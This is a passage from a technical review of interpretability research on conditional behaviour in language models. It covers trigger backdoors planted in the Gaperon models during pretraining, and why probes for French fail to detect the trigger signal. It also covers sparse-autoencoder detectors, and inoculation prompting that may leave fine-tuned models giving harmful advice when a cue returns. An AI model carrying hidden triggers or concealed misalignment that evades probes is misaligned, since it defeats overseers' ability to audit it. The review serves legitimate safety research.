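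Thavarasa and Sukumar repeated the test in six languages on all three models, giving 18 combinations. They set the criterion for success in advance. At the layer where changing the number had the most effect, copying from the prompt with both changes had to alter the answer at least 60% of the time, and copying from the prompt with the words exchanged could alter it at most 20% of the time. Every combination passed except Qwen3-8B in Tamil, at 57%. They attribute the failure to their rule for choosing the layer, since changing the number alters both the condition and the answer and so has a nearly constant effect across several layers. This explanation is reasonable because Qwen3-8B meets the criterion in all six languages at the layer where the condition is clearest.

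The copied activation might hold the number rather than the truth value, since a 3 copied into the base run would also produce "cat". Two results suggest that it holds the truth value. The activation at the number's own token matters most around layers 14 and 15, and its influence disappears by layer 20. A single direction trained to separate true from false accounted for 67% of the patching effect, compared with 3% for a random direction. Neither result is decisive, because the model could have moved the number itself to the last token. Thavarasa and Sukumar note that copying the activation between prompts with different thresholds would settle the question, but they did not try it. For instance, 6 fails the test "greater than 7" but passes the test "greater than 5". If the activation were copied from the first prompt to the second, the answer would change if it stored "false" but not if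 it stored 6.

If a fine-tuned model has a trace of its rule on uncued inputs, that trace might contain a similar signal that the condition is unmet. But in the prompted case, the condition is unmet because a number is below the threshold, and the prompt still states the rule. An uncued input to a fine-tuned model contains neither the cue nor any mention of the rule.

### A direction that works for one pair of words

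After finding where the model represents the condition, Thavarasa and Sukumar looked for a part of the model that turns it into an answer. If models had a general component, it should work for any pair of answer words. At the layer where the answer word takes over, they trained a small set of directions so that exchanging the activations' components along them would swap the answers "dog" and "cat". In all three models this worked on every held-out test item, even with a single direction. When they applied the same directions to prompts with the answers "fox" and "owl", the answer changed at most 1.3% of the time.

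The first test alone would have looked like proof of a general component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a trained direction can control the output even though the model doesn't normally use it. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 on one prompt and −1 on another, but no later layer uses it. The second would change the answer if it were positive, but it is 0 on both prompts. Neither number explains why the model treats the prompts differently.

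Next, we patch along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71), copying from the prompt with activation (1, 0) to the prompt with activation (−1, 0). Their projections are 0.71 and −0.71, a difference of about 1.41. Adding 1.41 times the direction to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second number is now positive, so the answer changes. The difference between the prompts came from the first number and the effect on the output came from the second, although the model never connects the two. Training a direction to change the answer can easily produce such a combination. Makelov and colleagues argue that this problem is less likely in the residual stream than in the hidden activations inside a layer, but testing the direction on new material is still a useful safeguard.

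In Gemma-3-4B, the direction trained on English prompts also worked almost perfectly when the rule was in Tamil or Chinese, as long as the answers were still "dog" and "cat". The direction seems specific to those two words rather than to the language or the rule. Training on two pairs of words at once did not produce a general component either. The resulting directions worked on both trained pairs but failed on "fox" and "owl". The search could have missed a nonlinear component or one in another location.

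Trait directions need the same kind of test. By the uniformity criterion in the previous section, a direction found with medical answers should also work on other subjects.

### A trigger planted in pretraining

The Gaperon models are open French-English language models with a deliberate *backdoor*, a hidden rule linking a trigger to a response. The developers inserted 25,600 English passages that switch to French after a sequence of three Latin words, and another 25,600 that switch to German after a different sequence. Each passage appeared once in a training run of trillions of tokens. *Gaperon* (2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model switched to French on 98.9% of new English documents containing the French trigger, and to German on 98.3% of those containing the German trigger.

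This case is closer to a fine-tuned conditional policy, because the weights store the rule and the input contains only the cue. Unlike in inoculation prompting, however, training also penalized the model for showing the behavior without the cue, because the data included a huge amount of trigger-free English text that continues in English.

### Trigger heads and language heads

A trigger might work through its own components or through those that ordinarily produce the behavior. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* by examining *attention heads*, which move information from one token to another. To find the heads that respond to the trigger, they compared English passages containing the real trigger with the same passages containing fake Latin phrases of equal length. They then patched each head and measured how much more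 likely the first word of a French or German continuation became. To find the heads that ordinarily set the output language, they compared trigger-free French or German passages with their English equivalents.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, five of the ten most influential heads for the French trigger were also among the ten most influential for ordinary French, and six were shared for German. The overlap ranged from three to six heads across the three model sizes, while two random selections of ten heads would rarely share any. Many of the same heads were also influential for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers, so the trigger training did not create these language heads.

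Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers "hijack" existing language components. The evidence is stronger for German than for French. Disabling the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict, both after the trigger and in ordinary use, but it barely affected how well the two larger models predicted French text. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on so much French that they have other ways to produce it. That may be right, but it also means that the French trigger can activate the shared heads without depending on them.

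If a trained trigger works mainly through ordinary components, an auditor who searches for unusual ones may find nothing. The auditor might instead monitor the components that normally produce a behavior, such as writing in French, but those components are also active when a user asks for French.

### A signal that language probes miss

In a second study, the same five researchers followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, scored each run by how strongly the model favored a set of French words over a set of English words as the next word. They also ran the model with noise in place of the trigger, which removed most of the preference for French. They then copied activations from the triggered run into this corrupted run and calculated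 how much of the preference came back:

recovery = (patched score − corrupted score) / (triggered score − corrupted score)

The median score was 5.5 with the trigger and about −0.9 with noise, so a component with 62% recovery would raise the score from −0.9 to about 3.1.

Kulumba and colleagues found that the model processes the trigger in three stages. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the activation at the last token. No head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, where the feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately) add nothing to it. Finally, the feed-forward block in the last layer (62% recovery) converts the signal into a preference for French words.

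The model learned a broader rule than the one its developers planted. Its circuit responds to the right tokens in roughly the right order. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, the share of prompts on which the model favored French fell from 98% to 12%. But when they rearranged the three words and kept each one intact, the model still favored French at least 96% of the time for four of the five other word orders, and 70% of the time for the complete reversal.

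The most important result for interpreting traces is that a probe for French can miss the trigger's effect in the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes classified ordinary French correctly at every layer, but on triggered prompts they gave French a probability near zero between layers 17 and 26, just before the model produced French. Overwriting the last token's activation at any layer with one from a corrupted run eliminated the preference for French, which showed that the trigger's signal was still present. When they replaced the trigger with common English words instead of noise, which disturbs the model less, overwriting still removed about 95% of the effect at the three layers they checked. This result is unavoidable in the final layers, because the model predicts the next word from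 that activation. It is more informative in the middle layers, where later attention heads could in principle have retrieved the trigger's information again from its earlier tokens.

Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a signal traveling in a subspace orthogonal to the natural French direction. Their own check makes that interpretation doubtful, because different sentence pairs gave a consistent French direction only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, there was no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a probe for French does not detect the signal.

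The probes may also have failed simply because they learned to recognize French text, and a triggered prompt contains only English followed by Latin. "English" is arguably the correct classification. The trigger's signal concerns the language of the text to come, which the probes never learned to predict.

Trait directions could have the same limitation. Experimenters usually compute them from activations recorded while a model gives harmful or harmless answers, so the directions reflect the text being written. A signal that a harmful answer should come next may lie along a different direction. If so, a projection of zero on the trait direction would be weak evidence that the model has no trigger, and the part of a trace outside the trait direction could encode the rule.

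### Detectors and causal handles

Overwriting a whole activation can stop the trigger but also damage the rest of the model's output. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for smaller targets using *sparse autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers can then test each feature separately.

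They first looked for features that respond specifically to the trigger, by comparing three kinds of text:

- English prompts ending in the trigger.
- Ordinary requests to translate English into French or German.
- Random samples of the pretraining data, with all triggers removed.

Without the translation requests, a feature that is active whenever French is about to appear would look like a trigger feature. Antoun and colleagues scored each feature by its F1, which combines precision (the share of the feature's activity that occurs on triggered prompts) with recall (the share of triggered prompts that activate it). An F1 of 1 means the feature is active on every triggered prompt and no others.

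A feature with a high F1 is a *detector*. It is also a *causal handle* if removing it from triggered prompts suppresses the language switch, or if adding it to prompts without the trigger produces one. The table gives the results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the best result from several autoencoders, so the figures in a row may come from different autoencoders.

| Trigger | Location of features | Best F1 | Outputs in target language after adding a feature | Drop in target-language outputs after removing features |
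|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | Feed-forward output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three locations contain features that detect the trigger almost perfectly, but only the residual stream contains features that control the behavior. In the best French run, one autoencoder had a feature that detected the trigger with an F1 of 0.999. Removing up to ten of that autoencoder's highest-scoring features cut the share of French outputs from 82% to 3%. Adding one of those features on English prompts without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.

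A feature can also score well as a detector of one trigger without being specific to it. In that autoencoder, the feature that best detected the French trigger also best detected the German trigger. Because neither set of comparison prompts included the other trigger, a feature that responds to both could still score almost perfectly. Such a feature might indicate that some trigger is present, but it could not determine the language by itself.

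Features near the output can be related to the behavior without controlling it. At layer 31, the last layer, the best French feature was active on 95% of triggered prompts but also on much other text. A gradient-based calculation ranked it among the features that contributed most to French words. Yet adding it produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing it along with the other candidates did not reduce the share of French outputs, which rose from 71% to 77%. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a language choice the model had already made.

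The same division appears in models without backdoors. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. They scored how closely each feature matched the words that activated it and how strongly it promoted related words in the output. Few features scored highly on both. Features in early layers mostly matched the input, while those in late layers mostly affected the output. One early feature responded to the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary", instead of writing about primary things. Discarding the features with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective.

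Negative results from these interventions need careful interpretation. An autoencoder only approximates the activations it rebuilds, and a poor approximation can break the trigger even when no feature is removed. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted a removal test only if at least half of the triggered prompts still switched language after rebuilding alone. Results also depend on the autoencoder's design. A second design found equally good French detectors at layer 15, but adding its features produced French only 2% of the time, and removing them lowered the rate by only 6 points. To an experimenter using only that design, the layer would have seemed to have no features that control the French trigger.

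Positive results can also mislead. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on data without any triggers, to imitate an auditor who suspects a backdoor but does not know the phrase. These autoencoders still found features at layer 15 that switched the output on untriggered prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93% of the time. The features can control the output language, but nothing shows that the trigger works through them. Removing the features could not test this, because rebuilding the activations with these autoencoders had already stopped most of the triggered switching.

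The German figure also casts doubt on one of the paper's explanations. Antoun and colleagues suggest that the German trigger features could suppress German but not produce it because the model saw little German in training. Yet the model produced German readily when they added a different feature. The trigger features may be necessary for the switch but not sufficient, as when a behavior requires two signals at once.

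Likewise, steering can show that moving activations along a trait direction changes how harmful a model's outputs are, but not that a small shift along that direction on uncued inputs has any effect. Testing the shift requires the removal test from the previous section.

### A constant change with a conditional effect

None of the Gaperon studies compared the models with versions trained without the triggers, so they don't measure whether learning a trigger affects a model when the trigger is absent. The triggered behavior is also a harmless change of language, which is very different from a character trait such as a tendency to give harmful advice. Kulumba and colleagues caution that triggers learned in fine-tuning, or triggers for harmful behavior, may work differently.

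One fine-tuning experiment suggests that adding the same vector to a model's activations on every input can sometimes produce conditional behavior. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe options otherwise. They did this once with a LoRA adapter and once by learning a single vector, which they added at the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present. Both methods were almost perfectly accurate on new examples of the same kind.

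A constant vector can have a conditional effect through attention. At each token, an attention head compares a query with the earlier tokens to select which ones to read from. The added vector can change the last token's query so that it matches the trigger. If the trigger is present, the head reads from it and the model gives the risky answer. Otherwise, the query has no match. Wang and colleagues supported this account by restoring the original model's queries at the last token, from the altered layer onward, which stopped the trigger from working. They describe the evidence as preliminary, and they did not show that the LoRA adapter had learned the same mechanism.

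The result still complicates the idea of a gate that stays closed when the cue is absent, because training here adds the full vector to every input and the condition takes effect only in later layers. Comparing activations before and after training, at the layer where the vector enters, would show the same large change on cued and uncued inputs, as if the model had acquired a global disposition. That change would fail Harding's information criterion for representing the cue, even though it would cause the model to follow the rule.

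Measuring activations in later layers could reveal the difference, since they should diverge between cued and uncued inputs once the heads read from the trigger. Asking the model whether it has a backdoor would probably not help, because both trained versions did worse than the original model when Wang and colleagues tested this.

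## Models inoculated against harmful medical advice

Unlike the backdoor experiments, a study from August 2026 involves a harmful trait and includes matched controls. A researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct four times on the same bad medical advice, with identical settings, and changed only the system prompt in the training examples. The researcher trained a fifth copy on correct medical advice. The table compares these five models with the original.

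| Model | Training data | System prompt in training | Harmful answers without that prompt | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninoculated | Bad advice | None | 37.4% | 69.4% |
| Malicious-prompt | Bad advice | "You are a malicious, evil assistant." | 3.6% | 75.4% |
| Neutral-fact | Bad advice | One of three facts, such as "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." | 14.3% | 75.8% |
| Paraphrase | Bad advice | One of 2,500 rewordings of the malicious prompt | 16.7% | 75.6% |
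| Correct-advice | Correct advice | None | 4.0% | 76.0% |
| Original | – | – | 3.7% | 75.2% |

The harmful answers are responses to 41 questions unrelated to medicine. Another language model graded them, using the thresholds described earlier. Only the uninoculated model scored noticeably lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so the inoculated models are not harmless merely because training damaged them.

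Training with the malicious prompt reduced the rate of harmful answers to the original model's level, and the researcher tested two explanations. Under *reframing*, which is close to the surprise explanation described earlier, the model doesn't become harmful because the prompt already accounts for the bad answers. Under *conditionalization*, the model becomes as harmful as it would have without the prompt, but behaves that way only when the prompt is present. Both explanations predict few harmful answers once the prompt is removed, so the researcher also measured activations.

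### The direction and the first internal test

The researcher built a trait direction by subtracting the original model's mean activation at layer 24 from the uninoculated model's. Removing this direction from the uninoculated model's activations reduced its rate of harmful answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, and its coherence score rose slightly. Removing a random direction of the same size reduced the rate only to 21.1%.

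The harmful answers therefore depend on something along this direction. But a direction built this way also contains medical subject matter, and a random direction contains almost none. A stricter comparison would remove the direction that leads from the original model to the correct-advice model. If that barely reduced the harmful answers, the medical subject matter would be unlikely to explain the first result.

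The first internal test examined whether the meaning of the training prompt mattered. The researcher reasoned that, if reframing is at work, prompts requesting malice should leave less of the direction in the model than prompts stating neutral facts, even when both suppress harmful answers equally. A regression across the three inoculated models, adjusted for behavior and response length, showed no such effect. On a scale where 1 is the full distance between the uninoculated and original models, the estimated effect of meaning was −0.007 (95% interval −0.052 to 0.039). This version used eight standard questions, and the researcher pre-registered it before the first training run. Versions with 48 and 41 questions gave estimates of 0.004 and 0.007, with narrower intervals that also included zero.

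Adjusting for response length was a sensible precaution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in response length largely explained why models seemed to lose their misalignment after only a few good examples.

The null result is still weak evidence against reframing. Only one of the three models had neutral prompts, so the narrow intervals don't reflect how much the result would vary with other prompts. The adjustment for behavior is a more basic problem. If a meaningful prompt stops the trait from forming, it should reduce both the harmful answers and the internal trace. A comparison at equal behavior removes that shared reduction, so it would detect reframing only if reframing changed the activations more than the change in answers would predict.

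### A smaller trace than a harmless fine-tune

The researcher placed each model between the uninoculated model and the original according to its projection on the direction:

position = (uninoculated − model) / (uninoculated − original)

A position of 0 means the model has moved as far from the original as the uninoculated model has, and 1 means it has not moved. If the original model's projection were 10 and the uninoculated model's were 20, the malicious-prompt model's would be about 12.9, giving a position of (20 − 12.9) / (20 − 10) = 0.71. The correct-advice model's projection would be about 16.1, giving a position of 0.39.

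| Model, without its training prompt | Position | Uncued trace as a share of the uninoculated model's shift |
|---|---|---|
| Uninoculated | 0 | 100% |
| Correct-advice | 0.39 | 61% |
| Paraphrase | 0.51 | 49% |
| Neutral-fact | 0.59 | 41% |
| Malicious-prompt | 0.71 | 29% |
| Original | 1 | 0% |

All three inoculated models have an uncued trace, but each trace is smaller than that of a model trained on correct medical advice, which never saw harmful advice. That model moved twice as far in the same direction as the malicious-prompt model, whose 29% might look like a weak form of the trait without this comparison. The researcher therefore added a second scale on which the correct-advice model is at 1. Dividing by 0.388, the correct-advice model's unrounded position on the first scale, puts the inoculated models at 1.84, 1.52 and 1.32, all beyond the harmless reference.

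Simple subtraction using the earlier three-part sum doesn't explain these numbers. If the correct-advice model's 61% is the effect of topic and format, subtracting it from the malicious-prompt model's 29% should leave the rule plus the leaked trait, but the result is −32 percentage points. The rule may point away from the trait, as in the earlier example of a gate with a negative value. More likely, topic and format had a smaller effect on the malicious-prompt model than on the correct-advice model when measured.

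The test conditions give a reason to expect this. The correct-advice model had no special system prompt in training or testing, so the two contexts matched. (Both probably contained a default sentence, because Qwen's software inserts one when the user supplies no system prompt.) The inoculated models were always trained with a special prompt and tested without it. If fine-tuning ties what a model learns to the context in which it learned it, removing the prompt should weaken everything the inoculated models learned, including medical vocabulary and answer format.

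Settling this would require the harmless control proposed earlier, a model fine-tuned on correct advice under the malicious prompt. If its uncued trace were also about 29%, subject matter and format would be enough to explain the inoculated model's trace. If it had almost no trace, something else, such as the rule or a leak, would have to explain the 29%. The neutral-fact model needs its own counterpart, trained on correct advice under the same facts. The two-by-two design described in "Internal drift compared with a harmless fine-tune" includes this kind of model.

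### Restoring the training prompt

Measurements without the training prompt can't distinguish a harmful tendency that never formed from one that is switched off. The researcher therefore restored each model's training prompt and repeated the internal measurement. Any system prompt changes a model's activations, so the researcher subtracted the original model's activations under the same prompt.

| Model | Trace without the prompt | Trace with the prompt restored | Harmful answers without the prompt | Harmful answers with the prompt restored | Original model's harmful answers under the same prompt |
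|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious-prompt | 29% | 64% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Neutral-fact | 41% | 55% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| Paraphrase | 49% | 61% | – | – | – |

This table covers harmful answers to the eight standard questions, which the researcher asked 200 times with each of five random seeds. That is why the uncued rates are lower than on the 41 questions.

The internal measure moved back toward the uninoculated model in all three cases. Relative to the correct-advice model, the inoculated models were at 0.50 to 0.53, about halfway. The subtraction rules out the simplest explanation, that the prompt moves every model equally, so fine-tuning must have changed how these models respond to their training prompts. But the researcher added this test after seeing the pre-registered results, so the finding is better treated as a lead to follow up.

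The correct-advice model is also an uncertain reference here because it had never seen these prompts. The figures from the two scales imply that its own trace shrank under the malicious prompt, from 61% of the uninoculated model's shift to between 28% and 44%, depending on whether the researcher measured the uninoculated model with or without the prompt. A harmless fine-tune's trace therefore seems to weaken in an unfamiliar context, as the explanation of the negative remainder requires. Part of the rise in the inoculated models could then be the trace of their medical training returning in the context they were trained in. A model trained on correct advice under the malicious prompt would show how large that part is.

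The behavioral results differ sharply between the two prompts. The original model gave harmful answers 39.7% of the time under the same sentence that raised the trained model's rate from 0.0% to 36.8%. Training on bad advice therefore added nothing to the original rate, and the rise doesn't show that the sentence recovered a hidden trait. The neutral fact had almost no effect on the original model, so the rise to 22.6% in the neutral-fact model must come from training, which is good evidence that this model learned a conditional policy. The restored-prompt comparison was the study's other pre-registered result.

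Any test that restores a cue needs this control. For instance, the 48.1% that Kwon and colleagues measured under the malicious prompt does not by itself show how much the fine-tuning contributed. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) fine-tunes three other models on three harmful datasets, then restores the inoculation prompts and treats them as learned triggers. All five training variants it compares involve fine-tuning, so comparing them can't show whether a prompt is a learned trigger or an instruction the original model would also follow.

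*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a case closer to the neutral fact, a model trained with system prompts that contained a special token standing for a quarantined environment. On questions unlike the training data, the model's misalignment score was 0.17 by default and 0.37 when the prompt mentioned quarantine. The words "sandbox" and "simulation" also raised the score. The paper reports that the cues have this effect only after fine-tuning, so the model must have learned the connection during fine-tuning.

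### What equal rates can conceal

The malicious-prompt model and the original model may produce harmful answers at similar rates for different reasons. For example, fine-tuning could have replaced some openly villainous answers with bad advice that sounds plausible, leaving the overall rate about the same.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, report a pattern that could reveal such a change. They fine-tuned six models on harmful datasets, in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and gave them 822 questions that could be answered harmfully. For each question, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activation on the training questions. The fine-tuned model's answers tended to be more harmful on questions closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They found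 no such trend when they made a model act evil with a prompt instead of harmful fine-tuning.

The same analysis could compare the two models when both are given the malicious sentence. If the fine-tuned model is only following the instruction, its harmful answers should be spread across subjects much as the original model's are. If the answers come from its training, they should be concentrated on questions that resemble requests for medical advice. A difference in distribution between the two models would be evidence that fine-tuning changed the model, even though their overall rates of harmful answers are almost equal.

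The result also depends on the original model. The researcher points out that the 39.7% rate reflects how Qwen's developers trained it to refuse harmful instructions. A model that refused to play a malicious assistant would have a rate near zero, so any harmful answers after fine-tuning would stand out. But the prompt might not inoculate such a model. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) notes that the method becomes unreliable when the prompt cannot elicit the trait, either because the model refuses or because it lacks the ability. Restoring a prompt that inoculates well will therefore probably reveal little, because the original model already obeys it.

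### The recovered bad advice

The researcher also tested whether the models had learned to give bad medical advice. The models answered medical questions held out from training, and a grader scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how closely it matched the bad advice in the training data.

| Model | Without the training prompt | With it restored |
|---|---|---|
| Uninoculated | 0.765 | – |
| Malicious-prompt | 0.048 | 0.787 |
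| Neutral-fact | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| Paraphrase | 0.292 | 0.762 |

Without its prompt, the malicious-prompt model scored no higher than the original model, but with the prompt it scored slightly higher than the uninoculated model. Tan and colleagues had reported that inoculated models still learn the narrow task, and the researcher concludes that they learn it only conditionally.

The researcher gives no score for the original model under the malicious sentence, a control that changed the interpretation of the previous test. A model willing to act evil on general questions would probably give some dangerous medical advice too, so the rise from 0.048 to 0.787 can't all be credited to training. Some of it very likely can, because the training data contains particular kinds of bad advice that an openly evil answer might not match closely. The three restored scores are also nearly the same, even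 though one of the prompts is a remark about mosquitoes. The missing control matters much less for the neutral-fact model, because the original model behaved normally under neutral facts.

### Whether the misalignment is hidden

The researcher concludes that inoculation prompting hides misalignment instead of removing it, and that the model becomes as misaligned as it would without inoculation, with the prompt triggering the misalignment. The results for the neutral-fact model support the first claim well. This model gives almost no harmful answers to the eight questions by default but many when the fact is added back to the prompt, and it differs clearly from the original model when both are given the fact.

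The claim is much weaker for the malicious prompt, which is the version of the method its inventors proposed. The broad harmful behavior that returned with this prompt was no greater than the original model's under the same prompt. The remaining evidence is the internal measure, which has no comparison with a harmless model trained under the same prompt, and the medical score, which has no comparison with the original model. Together they make it likely that the fine-tuned model learned to give bad medical advice when told to be malicious, but they don't show that it acquired a broad harmful tendency beyond the one the prompt already produced in the original model.

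The internal measurements also don't fully support the phrase "as misaligned as usual". Even with the prompts restored, the inoculated models had moved only 55% to 64% as far as the uninoculated model. The gap could mean that a weaker tendency formed, or that part of the direction reflects differences between the prompts.

A switch also does not imply a masked trait, since a closed gate would give the same answers. To help distinguish the two, the researcher planned to add the direction at increasing strength and record the strength at which half of each model's answers became harmful. That strength should be lower for a model with a dormant tendency. The inoculated models became incoherent before they reached that point, so the researcher could not complete the test.

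The two inoculated models pose different risks for a developer. The system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" already makes the original model misbehave about as often as the model inoculated with it, so that inoculation adds little new risk. The neutral-fact model has a new weakness, and it also responds to facts that were not in its training (see "Prompts that resemble the cue without matching it").

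### Explaining away and learned context

The dispute over why inoculation works is partly about how much a prompt leaves for training to teach. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) gives a formal version of the reframing idea, which it calls explaining away. Let q be the probability of an answer that the training signal favors, and let π₀ be the original model's probability of giving it. Leaving out a scaling factor and a constant, the pressure to make the answer more likely is

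pressure = log(q / π₀)

Suppose q is 20% for a harmful answer that the original model gives 0.1% of the time under a neutral prompt. The pressure is then log(200), or about 5.3. If a malicious prompt raises the original model's probability of giving that answer to 10%, the pressure falls to log(2), or about 0.7, so the weights need to change much less.

Grant and colleagues measured how prompts changed a model's prediction error on their "evil" training data before fine-tuning. The average error on the training answers was 3.70. Prompts that asked for evil reduced it to 3.36, while neutral prompts raised it to 3.83. Nadaf found a related effect in the first step of training, where a framing that made the bad behavior unsurprising reduced the push toward broad misalignment. A scrambled version of the same length had only about a tenth of the effect. Nadaf did not check whether the fully trained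 models differed in the same way.

Explaining away doesn't require the model to understand its situation. *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt with a temporary set of weights that already express the unwanted trait, and removes them after training. In one test, the training answers were in French written in a cipher, and the aim was to teach the model French but not the cipher. The adapters did this fairly reliably, while inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher. The adapters contain no statement that the training data is unusual or that bad behavior is acceptable, so the benefit does not require one.

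The neutral-fact model gave harmful answers 14.3% of the time, compared with 37.4% for the uninoculated model. Explaining away can't account for this difference. A fact about mosquitoes doesn't make bad medical advice more likely, so the pressure should have stayed near 5.3 and the two models should have been about equally harmful. Learned dependence on context does explain the difference, because the fact was present throughout training and absent from the test. But it doesn't explain why the malicious prompt worked so much better, unless a prompt's meaning also affects how strongly the model ties what it learned to that prompt.

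The paraphrase model helps to separate meaning from repetition:

| Prompt content | One prompt, or three | Thousands of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for malice | 3.6% harmful answers | 16.7% |
| Neutral fact | 14.3% | Not tested |

With few prompts, asking for malice was much more effective than stating a fact. One fixed sentence asking for malice was also much more effective than 2,500 paraphrases of it. Both meaning and repetition therefore seem to matter, although the paraphrases may also have elicited harmful answers less strongly than the original. If these are the only two factors, a model trained with thousands of unrelated facts should be almost as harmful as the uninoculated one.

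Other experiments also found that inoculation was less effective when the prompt varied. Grant and colleagues found that one fixed "evil" prompt reduced the trait score from 92 to 2, while a set of three reduced it to 32 and a set of ten only to 76. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke also fine-tuned a model on bad medical advice. Using thousands of rewordings of an inoculation prompt restored most of the narrow medical behavior but left only slight protection against broad misalignment. Misalignment was highest when the system prompts in training and testing matched. In their insecure-code experiment, changing the prompt from Qwen's default to "You are a helpful assistant." was enough to reduce it.

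A prompt that strongly elicits a behavior may still not inoculate well against it. Anthropic reports a noisy relationship between the two, and also that longer training weakened the protection in some cases.

### Why neutral prompts protect in some experiments only

Neutral prompts gave almost no protection in Grant and colleagues' experiments, but in the medical-advice study they eliminated all but about 38% of the harmful answers. Riché and Warncke's results fall between these two. In their medical experiment, a prompt describing a chess player partly suppressed broad misalignment but did not suppress the bad medical advice.

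One obvious difference is where the prompt goes. Grant and colleagues usually put it in the user's message and kept the same system prompt in training and testing, so removing it changed the context less. Changing the system prompt as well removed most of the trait that remained after inoculation but lowered the undefended model's score by only about 7 points, so context still matters in their models. But when they made the inoculation prompt the only system prompt in training and replaced it with Qwen's default in testing, neutral and random prompts still left all of the "evil" trait in place, so placement alone can't explain the disagreement.

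The kind of trait may matter more. Grant and colleagues trained on evil answers and tested for evil answers, whereas broad misalignment is a side effect of training on bad medical advice. When the context changes, a model might keep the behavior it was trained on and lose the side effects. The neutral-fact model fits this idea, because without its prompt it kept about 59% of the uninoculated model's gain in bad medical advice but only 31% of its gain in broad harmful answers (treating 0.048 as the original model's medical score). The paraphrase model does not fit, because it kept about 34% of the medical gain and 39% of the broad one.

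Riché and Warncke's other experiments also gave mixed results. Irrelevant prompts did not suppress Spanish or capital letters, which the data taught directly, but in another experiment they did suppress directly taught traits such as a playful style. Most of the data points come from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Riché and Warncke conclude that dependence on context explains part of the benefit of inoculation, and that genuine inoculation accounts for most of it when the method works well. The medical-advice study is consistent with that conclusion, but it used one base model, one harmful dataset and one adapter design, so it can't show how the balance between the two effects would change with a different model, dataset or adapter. Training models on Grant's "evil" data and on the medical data, with the same prompts, adapter and schedule, would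 test whether the data explains the difference in results.

### Looking for a purer direction

The correct-advice model's 61% trace shows how much the study's direction depends on things other than harm. In a simplified example, each model has two coordinates, one for medical subject and format and one for harm. The original model is at (0, 0), the correct-advice model at (0.78, 0) and the uninoculated model at (0.78, 0.62). The direction from the original to the uninoculated model is (0.78, 0.62), which has a length of almost exactly 1. The correct-advice model's projection onto this direction is 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.61, even though its harm coordinate is 0.

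An inoculated model with a projection of 0.29 could be at (0.37, 0), with some medical learning and no harm, or at (0, 0.46), with no medical learning and about three-quarters of the uninoculated model's harm. The projection doesn't distinguish these cases. The ablation test doesn't either, because removing the whole direction from the uninoculated model removes the harmful part along with the rest.

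The simplest improvement would be to subtract the correct-advice model's mean activation from the uninoculated model's, since the researcher already has both models. In the example, this gives (0, 0.62). The first inoculated model would have no trace along that direction, and the second would have a large one. Real models would not separate so neatly, since good and bad advice differ in wording, but the subtraction would mostly cancel out the medical subject and the question format.

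A model's misalignment direction can depend on the format of its training data. Earlier work found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets shared nearly the same misalignment direction, which suggested that the direction was general. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets with similar formats, such as medical and financial advice, where the cosine similarity was 0.77, but between medical advice and insecure code it was −0.04. When they rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content, the new direction had a similarity of only 0.46 to the old one. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more misaligned. A direction from one fine-tuned model may therefore not measure harmfulness even in another harmful model.

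Directions extracted before any harmful fine-tuning, such as Grant and colleagues' "evil" direction, avoid some of these problems. Training on evil answers with no defense moved the activations 5.7 units along this direction, and inoculation with three prompts moved them 2.2 units, or 39% as far. This is close to the traces in the medical-advice study, but the inoculated model still gave many evil answers, so its behavior already showed some leakage. The comparison also has no harmless fine-tune, so the share of the movement due to ordinary training is unknown.

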